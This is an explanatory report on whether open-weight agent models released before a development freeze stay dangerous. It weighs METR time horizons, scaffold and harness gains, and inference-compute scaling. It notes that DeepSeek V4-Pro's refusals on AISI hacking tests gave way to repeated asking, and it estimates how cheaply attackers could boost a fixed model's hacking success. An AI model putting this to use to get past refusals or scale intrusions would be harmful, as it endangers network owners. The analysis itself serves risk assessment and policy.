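# Whether open-weight agent models already released stay dangerous without further training

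## What is the frozen stock, and what is in dispute?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI have all released such models. The stronger ones now work as agents, which means a program runs the model in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. An agent can write and test software, and it can also carry out part of an attack on a computer network. Some people want a restriction regime, a set of rules that stops the training or open release of more capable agent models, partly because they worry about this kind of misuse.

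Such rules would affect only future development, so every copy already downloaded would still work. The frozen stock is all open-weight agent models in circulation on a given date, assuming nobody adds stronger models or does large training runs on the existing ones afterwards. The dispute is over whether that stock would matter more or less with each year after a freeze in, say, 2027, 2028 or 2030.

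### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens (each roughly a short word or part of one), passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. A large model has billions of them (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The developer sets their values by training the model. The weights are then stored in files, and running the model does not change them.

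The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the files on its own machines and gives customers access through an online service, so it can watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, and it calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" where the model has dangerous capabilities. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but whoever holds the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without any further training by asking a few more times.

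Microsoft and NVIDIA also conclude in a joint paper that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They add that a system's risk depends on the model and its use, not only on its openness. A developer can slow the spread by taking down the official download, but this does not affect the copies people already have, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The same permanence benefits honest users, who get a model to build on that no provider can change or switch off.

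### The agent loop, and what can change around fixed weights

By itself a model only continues text. To turn it into an agent, someone wraps it in a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory, planning and checks. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold assembles an input: the goal, a description of the tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
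2. The model writes a reply that contains an action, for example a command to run a program.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches its limit of tokens or time.

The weights are used only in step 2. Everything else depends on ordinary software and money, so people can keep improving it after a freeze. They can write a better scaffold, connect new tools, or buy cheaper hardware. They can also use more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model, by allowing longer runs or more attempts. The training data contain little or nothing after a certain date, but a scaffold can fetch newer documents and add them to the input. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small amount of data, does change the weights, but the definition of the frozen stock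 permits it as long as the run stays small.

So the frozen stock has no single level of capability. What it has is an effective ceiling: the hardest task the stock can complete at a stated date with the best scaffold, tools and affordable compute of that date. In symbols, with *S* for the stock and *H* for the hardest task that a given combination completes,

ceiling(*t*) = max over models *m* in *S* of *H*(*m*, scaffold at *t*, tools at *t*, compute at *t*)

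If a task stays the same, such as breaking into one particular unpatched server, whoever could do it in 2027 can keep the 2027 scaffold and do it again in 2035. The ceiling for unchanging tasks can therefore stay level or rise, but it ordinarily can't fall, except that a tool might depend on an online service that disappears, or computation might become more expensive. If old models do become less dangerous, it must be because the targets change or because something else makes the old models irrelevant.

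### Measuring the ceiling: the time horizon

Researchers often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR chose length because agents seem to fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step, according to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

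The procedure is laid out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. (For some tasks it has no reliable human times and falls back on expert estimates.) It then picks a suitable scaffold for the model, lets the agent make six independent runs at every task, and checks the runs for cheating. To the results it fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

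*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of thirty minutes.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also easily misread as the time an agent can run unattended, which it does not measure.

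METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, also has few long tasks: when METR (2026) released it, 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, when it put Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, on the chart. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than the old ones. The 16-hour limit is therefore specific to the 1.1 suite and applies to any horizon measured on it.

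For values below the limit, the general trend seems more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026), in its March analysis of modelling assumptions, thought that noise in the task lengths might be inflating the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for this could cut them by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30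 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. For computer work that depends on vision, METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at data from inside AI companies and put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment of his own, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap comes from measuring against different people, since an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but Naam is probably right that this does not explain all of it. An attacker's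 work can also be messy, so a 12-hour horizon is not a good reason to expect a model to do 12 hours of a competent criminal's work.

METR's time horizon for an open-weight model depends on the scaffold and token budget METR used when it tested the model. The choice of scaffold matters for the frozen stock because someone with a better one may later get more out of the same weights.

### The persistence claim and the fading claim

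The persistence claim is that released models stay dangerous, and that the danger grows as the things around them improve. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that released models stay dangerous because later safety work does not reach them. He expects a model that resists misuse today to be trivial to misuse in 2035, and some of its capabilities, above all in biology, to be as deadly then as they are now. His other examples, such as planes crashing after an attack on air traffic control, are guesses, as he acknowledges, and his argument does not depend on them.

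Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that open weights are riskier because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He grants that open models also help defenders, but thinks this is little comfort in biology, where a capable enough model could help weaponize a virus quickly while defences would take years even in the best case. He does not ask for a ban on open weights, and he regards models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Critics answer that Anthropic sells closed models and gains from fear of cheaper open ones, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

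For the danger to grow, the weights must not only remain available but also contain unused capability that later scaffolds and budgets can draw out. AISI gives a modest reason to expect some. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them. A slight underestimate doesn't show that the danger will grow steadily for ten years, and the size of the effect needs to be measured.

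The opposing "fading" claim is that old releases matter less as better models and better defences appear. AISI's own advice on managing open-weight risk supports the part about better models. It suggests that developers make a harmful system obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer version, which makes sense only if users, including at least some malicious ones, switch to the new version.

The gap between model generations can be wide. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's newest model broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Both are closed models, which AISI tested without their public guardrails. But the result shows the intuition behind the claim that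 released models become less dangerous over time, since an attacker with access to the new model would have little use for the old one.

In July 2026 more than 70 large companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open models "broaden defensive capability" and let people find and fix vulnerabilities, CBS News reports. They were opposing a prohibition and not directly discussing old releases, but their argument extends naturally to them. If defenders use strong models to find and fix vulnerabilities, old models will have fewer to exploit. In one small example of defensive use, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because closed models misclassified the work as an attack and refused it.

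AISI adds that defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare during the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI puts this lag at 4 to 7 months for cyberattack.

I think the dispute depends mainly on what "relevance" means. An old model loses relevance when attackers abandon it for a better open one, but nobody is safer, because the better one is more dangerous. A restriction regime would stop this replacement. After a freeze, the best model in the stock would have no open successor, and attackers who could not steal a closed model or trick their way into one would have to use the existing stock. The claim that released models lose relevance would then depend almost entirely on defence. A regime that forbids open release but lets closed models improve would give defenders ever better tools against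 a fixed stock of open models. One that stops all training of more capable models would limit both sides to models of about the same date, apart from whatever people can still build around them.

### Three senses of "dangerous"

People who disagree about old models may also mean different things by the word. At least three questions are worth keeping apart:

- Ability: can the model do a harmful task at all, under any conditions?
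- Ability against defences: can it do the task against the protections that real targets have at the time?
- Affordability: can it do the task at a price attackers will pay?

One of AISI's cyber tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, kept pace with a stronger closed model as far as step 11 before it stalled. This is evidence that GLM-5.2 has some hacking ability, but only weak evidence of how it would perform against defences, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

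AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but V4-Pro got less far. Failed runs are worth nothing to an attacker, so the relevant figure is the cost per success. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, lowering *c* doesn't help when *p* is 0. Otherwise, an attacker who keeps trying pays *c*/*p* on average for each success, plus the cost of telling the successes from the failures and any penalty for getting caught.

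The answers may also differ by the kind of harm. In cyberattacks, defenders can patch their systems, so a model's ability against defences could fall while its plain ability stays the same. It would fall unevenly, because many organisations run old systems that nobody updates. After the Astra result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised businesses to take such systems offline.

Defences against biological threats can't reach everyone overnight, and written guidance takes few tokens to generate. If an old model can help someone cause biological harm, neither defences nor the price of running it seems likely to remove the danger. The open questions are whether it can help and how much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work that text can't replace.

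Fraud depends heavily on the cost of each attempt, because a swindler can accept a tiny success rate if that cost is close to zero. The defences are partly banks' checks and partly victims' wariness, which may not improve much from year to year.

Abusive imagery comes mostly from image generators, not agents, and the harm begins when the image is made. Filters and police work can limit its spread, but they do not prevent someone with a private copy of the model from making it. A generator that could produce such images at release can still produce them ten years later.

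## How much does a better scaffold add to an unchanged model?

Published results seem to conflict on how much people could gain by rewriting scaffolds after a freeze. Some researchers have nearly doubled a fixed model's score by changing the software around it, while others have swapped scaffolds and changed the score by only one percentage point.

### What each part of a scaffold does

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), divides a scaffold's work into observation, context, control, action, state and verification. A fault in any of these can make a capable model fail.

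The interface to the computer determines which actions a model can take and what it gets back. The coding scaffold mini-swe-agent offers a single tool, the command line, and kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and puts no time limit on commands. Guo and colleagues credit an earlier scaffold, SWE-agent, with first showing that a redesigned interface can raise an unchanged model's score substantially.

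A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and in a long run the record of earlier steps outgrows that limit. The scaffold therefore has to manage the context, by shortening the record or moving parts of it into files that the model can open later. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave a hacking agent more turns per attempt and found that some runs then failed because the record no longer fitted.

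Their agent also got stuck, repeating one command until it ran out of turns. A scaffold can help by making the model write a plan first, split the task into smaller ones, or start again when nothing is changing.

Adding checks to a scaffold helps when the agent's work is nearly right. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) reports that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty. Having the agent look at the patch before submitting it raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

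A scaffold can also route part of a task to ordinary code. If a step follows fixed rules, such as tracking which object is in which room, a short program can do it with less compute than a model and without the mistakes a model might make. Scaffolds can hand any share of a task to code, so some of the most impressive results are hard to interpret.

### The 2023 estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt at a general figure in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They wanted to compare techniques that help with quite different tasks, so they converted each improvement into training compute:

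compute-equivalent gain = (training compute a plain model would need to reach the improved score) ÷ (training compute of the model that received the improvement)

If a scaffold lifts a model to a score that a plain model would need five times the training compute to reach, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The team took them from other people's published results without running experiments, and included fine-tuning and choosing among several answers as well as scaffolds. Published techniques are also usually ones that worked on the task their inventors chose. Models at the time had little training as agents, and asking them to reason step by step could help a lot. Developers now train models to do this without being asked, and Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly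 train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights too. A model released in 2027 will probably have less of this easy gain left, so multiplying its training compute by 5 or 20 to account for a later scaffold would overstate what the scaffold could add.

### A cheap improvement to a hacking agent

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, asked how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent with no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, and security puzzles from a high-school competition. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The team used 54 puzzles for development and another 36 for testing. With the original scaffold and up to 20 turns, the agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt.

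The budget was eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, which cost less than $36. The team tried five ways to spend it:

- making repeated attempts at the same puzzle
- allowing more turns in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its own workflow

Rewriting the prompt after a failed attempt worked best. The same model read the record of the attempt and wrote a few lines of advice, which the scaffold added to the next prompt. The best result was more than 81% of puzzles solved, a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline. The advice evidently helped, because these attempts solved more puzzles even though the budget allowed at most 15 of them, compared with 33 plain attempts.

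However, the 58% is for single attempts, while the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Much of the gain therefore comes from using more inference compute on repeated attempts. The redesigned workflow tests scaffolding more directly because the team scored it on single attempts. It beat the original, but the search was noisy and each round took about two of the eight hours. Raising the turn limit above 40 brought no further improvement.

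Repeated attempts also require a verifier, which is a reliable test of whether an attempt succeeded, and a target that returns to its starting state after a failure. An attacker may lack either one. A file on the attacker's own machine can be restored after each failure, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computation. Their headline figure is best read as applying to the parts of an attack that someone can rehearse offline.

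### Five scaffolds on one model

Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source coding agents, each a different scaffold around the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together, the five solved 184 different issues, but only 52 of those were solved by every scaffold.

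They conclude that the model could already solve the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another one solved, and that human designers leave a good deal of performance unused. This is partly right, but 37 is too high. A model's output varies, so the best scaffold would also solve more issues in five runs than in one, and some of the 37 are due to this kind of luck. The gap between 102 and 147 is better evidence because it compares whole scores. It amounts to 15 percentage points, and choosing the better scaffold costs nothing.

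### Scaffolds that another model writes

Another model can write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao et al., 2026), strong models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were four sets of theory-of-mind questions, which ask what the characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder saw 5% of the questions with their answers, wrote a scaffold, tried it out and revised it. GPT-5.4-mini then used the finished scaffold to answer 3,900 questions without further help from the builder.

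GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a harness. It scored higher with each of the 57 harnesses, averaging 76% across them and reaching 91% with the best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness, so in this case a good harness raised the score more than switching to the larger model did.

This is weaker evidence about the weights because of how the harnesses worked. In the 91% run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In another run they answered every question and still scored 88%, with the small model contributing essentially nothing. Across runs, the share of questions sent to code correlated with accuracy at 0.72, while longer reasoning by the model was associated with almost no gain. The tests suit code and fixed rules. One set's questions were generated from templates, and a program can exploit the pattern.

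If a program does a harmful job without calling the model, it would do the same job with any model or none, so a rule about weights would not affect it. Only the gain on questions that the model still answers is evidence of how dangerous already released models are. Qian and colleagues think that harnesses mostly make a model more reliable at using competence it already has. That seems a fair reading of the smaller gains, but it can't explain gains on questions that the model never received.

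Gains were also smaller for a stronger model. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 76% and averaged 87% with a harness. Every builder lowered its score on at least one of the four tests. The gain on each test correlated at 0.75 with how much room the model had left to improve.

*ReCreate* presents a more general form of automated search. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the records of a weaker model's attempts at about 20 practice tasks, works out why attempts failed, and edits the weaker model's prompts, tools, workflow and memory. With GPT-5-mini as the weaker model, the resulting scaffolds averaged 66% over 13 test sets, compared with 60% for the best of three standard human-designed methods.

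Most of that advantage came from narrow tasks. On problems with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the score rose from 64.5% to 77%. On the two sets of software issues, the margins were 1.4 and 1.8 points, or a handful of tasks. An older search method called ADAS, which uses only scores, not the records, averaged 56%, worse than the human designs. Hao and colleagues put the cost of an ADAS search at about $500 in one case, and their own method cost 36% to 82% less than ADAS. A criminal group could afford to search, but it could not count on finding a better scaffold than those already available for free.

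### Swapping one good scaffold for another

The best evidence for small gains comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 software tasks. Each model ran with three scaffolds: mini-swe-agent, OpenCode, and Pi, which also has separate tools for files. Models had 50 minutes per task, and only one attempt counted.

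GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling varied more, solving 84.1% with Pi and 91.6% with OpenCode. Across all runs, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run, which is a further reason to doubt that scaffolds accounted for all 37 extra issues in the GPT-4o comparison.

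The scaffold did change how many tokens Kimi K3 used per solved task, from 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent to 1.3 million under Pi. That halves the cost of each solved task for an attacker who pays by the token. But not every model benefits, since GLM-5.3 used about 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task regardless of the scaffold.

The test may understate the effect on success for two reasons. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored close to the maximum, so even a much better scaffold could have added only a few points. The tasks also come from public projects whose fixes are older than the models, and a model that has memorized a fix needs little help from its scaffold. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with its worst scaffold and 32 with its best, a difference of more than 20 percentage points. The two stronger models' scores barely changed between scaffolds even on these tasks, except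 that Kimi K3 scored lower with Pi.

Mini-swe-agent's developers describe it as a 100-line agent, yet the two strongest open models did about as well with it as with far more elaborate software. This suggests that a current model needs only a decent loop and a command line for ordinary coding work.

### When the scaffold does not suit the model

A scaffold that works well for one model can work badly for another. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested several pairings of model and scaffold on CORE-Bench v1.1, 39 tasks in which the agent has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 got 95% right with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but 51% with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did better with CORE-Agent, getting 100% right, compared with 92% with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

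The records give some idea of why. GPT-5.4 tried to read numbers off pictures of charts in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, against 1% with Codex CLI. In CORE-Agent runs, the agent was also more likely to give up on the original code and write a replacement, which succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for repairing the original. In some runs CORE-Agent had left broken links to the data files. Opus 4.6 repaired them and carried on, but in one such case GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published figure and submitted the wrong one.

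So a large part of the 44-point gap came from removing a handicap. Open-weight models can still gain in this way, because a tester or an attacker may well be using a scaffold built for another model. This is consistent with AISI's view that its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models.

### Putting the results on one scale

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these studies. Going from 96% to 98% halves the failures but looks trivial next to a rise from 50% to 60%. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), treat the two more fairly. They also connect to the time horizon. On the logistic curve that METR fits, the odds on a task of length *t* are

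*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

so multiplying the horizon *h* by *k* multiplies the odds by *k*^β. If β is 1, a scaffold that doubles the odds does as much as a doubling of the time horizon.

| Fixed model | What changed | Success rate | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent to Codex CLI (Nadgir and colleagues) | 51% to 95% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No harness to the best harness (Qian and colleagues) | 49% to 91% | 11 |
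| GPT-5.4-mini | No harness to the average harness (Qian and colleagues) | 49% to 76% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | One plain attempt to the best use of $36 (Wei and colleagues) | 58% to 81% | 3.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | No harness to the average harness (Qian and colleagues) | 76% to 87% | 2.1 |
| Inkling | Worst to best of three scaffolds (Dan and colleagues) | 84% to 92% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | Worst to best of five scaffolds (Hao and colleagues) | 34% to 49% | 1.9 |
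| Kimi K3 | Worst to best of three scaffolds (Dan and colleagues) | 96.0% to 97.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Best human design to automated search (Hao and colleagues) | 60% to 66% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Worst to best of three scaffolds (Dan and colleagues) | 95.6% to 96.6% | 1.3 |

These conversions are rough, because each test mixes tasks of different lengths, the best and worst of several scaffolds differ partly by chance, and the factor of 18 rests on only 39 tasks. But they show a fairly clear pattern and remove most of the apparent conflict. Choosing one competent general scaffold over another changes the odds by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2. The factors of 3 and above come from cases where the model started with no harness, an unsuitable one, or a single attempt. Gains are also larger on narrow tasks, because a builder can turn their regularities into code.

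The three open-weight models are much newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, yet their factors are similar to its factor. In this small sample, the gap between good and mediocre scaffolds has not obviously shrunk as models have improved.

The large factors matter less for the frozen stock than they seem to, because the effective ceiling already assumes the best scaffold available on a given date. Giving a badly equipped user that scaffold doesn't raise the ceiling, but it does let more people reach it, which may matter as much in practice. Raising the ceiling requires a scaffold better than the best existing one. Only one row of the table comes close to testing this, and in it automated search improved on standard human designs by a factor of 1.3.

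The exception is work for which nobody has yet written a good scaffold. Thousands of people have already tried to build one for general coding. For a specific kind of fraud or a particular stage of an intrusion, the best existing scaffold may be no more than a coding agent with a basic prompt, and the first serious attempt could bring a gain closer to 3 than to 1.3. Better scaffolds could therefore most plausibly keep an unchanged model dangerous for narrow, repetitive abuse with a clear test of success. This is less plausible for long attacks on unfamiliar networks, where much of the work can't be reduced to fixed rules and the target reacts.

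### Would the harnesses outlast a restriction?

If closed models become very good at writing harnesses and a government then restricts those models, the harnesses they had already written would remain. The harness that took GPT-5.4-mini to 91% is about 1,300 lines of Python and runs without the model that wrote it. Anyone can copy such a file, just as they can copy weights.

The restriction could only affect the supply of new harnesses. If it forbids open releases but lets closed models improve, that supply gets better every year. Qian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 build harnesses at four levels of reasoning effort, and the average score rose from 71% at the lowest level to 86% at the highest. Better builders would presumably raise scores further, with smaller gains as the weaker model approaches the limit of what it can do. If the rules instead stop all training of stronger models but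 leave existing closed models in service, builders stop improving, but people can still use them to make harnesses for new tasks.

A government could also withdraw the closed models entirely. The best scaffold builder left would then be the best open-weight model, building its own scaffold. In the theory-of-mind tests, GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points when it built its own, compared with an average of 27 to 31 for other builders on the same platforms. By that measure, self-building keeps between half and four fifths of the gain. The ReCreate results are less encouraging for an attacker, because the method failed to beat human designs in most domains when GPT-5-mini was its own optimizer. However, both are small models, and the strongest open-weight model available in 2027 should be a better builder than either.

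People can write harnesses too. With a theory-of-mind harness that human researchers designed, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94%, higher than with any harness that a model built. Restricting closed models would make building harnesses slower and more expensive, but would not prevent it.

Developers of closed models might try to stop the supply of attack harnesses by having their models refuse to build them. This could work for a harness with an obviously criminal purpose, but it is unlikely to work for a general coding scaffold, because legitimate users request the same thing and an attacker can adapt it afterwards.

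Scaffolds age. Two of the three that Dan and colleagues tested would not install on some of the older systems in their task set until the team patched those systems. The narrow scaffolds with the largest gains are probably the most fragile. A single mistake in one of their rules could lower performance by tens of percentage points in Qian and colleagues' tests, and a change in the target could have the same effect. These scaffolds would need continual repair, but the open-weight models already released are good at repairing software. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can no longer be withdrawn, solve more than 95% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

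## How far does more inference compute carry a fixed model?

An attacker can also use more computation with the same weights and scaffold. They can let a single run continue for longer, which gives the model time to explore, detect errors and try other approaches. They can also make many attempts from the same starting point and keep one that works. A longer run stops helping once the model is stuck, and repeated attempts don't help if the attacker can't recognise a success, can't start again, or has picked a task the model never solves.

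### Longer runs

Until late 2025, testers rarely saw much benefit from longer runs, because models soon lost track of the task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security-testing company Irregular, found that newer models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and its scaffold condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could keep going. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

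The gain looks larger when measured as a time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates 80% horizons on its short hacking tasks at two token budgets. For one recent closed model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. So twenty times the tokens made the horizon six or seven times longer, or about 50% longer per doubling if the gain was steady. The 14-hour figure is shaky because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

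Long tasks need a lot of tokens. By AISI's rough figures, even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", its 20-hour simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

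Some of the apparent growth in capability after a freeze would therefore arise only because earlier tests had small compute budgets. A rich attacker could have had the same performance on the day of release. Cheaper compute would make that performance affordable to more people, but it would raise the best performance anyone could get only on tasks that had been too expensive for everyone.

More tokens also don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six closed models far larger budgets than usual on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity:

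| Task set | Budget increase (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

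The two software rows start from budgets that were already large, and the mathematics row covers only 12 problems. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, test and revise, though they can't rule out a problem with their scaffold or grading. If they are right, larger budgets will improve hacking more than biological advice, because a model can't run the experiment to check its advice.

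A run can also be too long. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success on difficult tasks at different token budgets. The cost fell at first, as longer runs began to succeed, and then rose, because the extra tokens mostly went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it couldn't solve. Once the cost per success starts to rise, an attacker would do better to start a new run than to continue.

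### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a task, a tester records *n* attempts, counts the *c* that succeeded, and calculates

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from those recorded all failed. Wei and colleagues used 12 attempts per puzzle in their hacking experiments and averaged the result over all puzzles. If 3 of the 12 attempts at a puzzle succeed, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with a known probability *p*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

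A model's average success rate is a poor predictor of how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance at the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours. Its pass@1 is 50%. Ten attempts at every task raise the score to just under 67%, and further attempts barely help. A model with an even chance at every task would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but ten attempts would raise its score to 99.9%.

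McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Ten runs did much better on the expert questions (61% against 42%) and the medical conversations (78% against 50%). The advantage was small on tasks in a persistent computer environment (72% against 66% on TerminalBench, and about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath), and it appeared only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less, and the three newest did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. A model released in 2027 will probably do better with long runs, restarting only when a run has gone wrong.

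### Repetition needs a verifier and a reset

Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt that is. Suppose one attempt in 32 succeeds, and a faulty check wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. About 60% of the attempts that pass the check are then wrong, and making more attempts doesn't lower that proportion.

A reliable verifier can also help within a run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to the expert questions, and telling the models whether each answer was right nearly tripled the gain, from 9 points to 25. In the scores reported without that feedback, a run still received credit for any right answer. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered those scores on most task sets, because a model sometimes found the right answer and then abandoned it.

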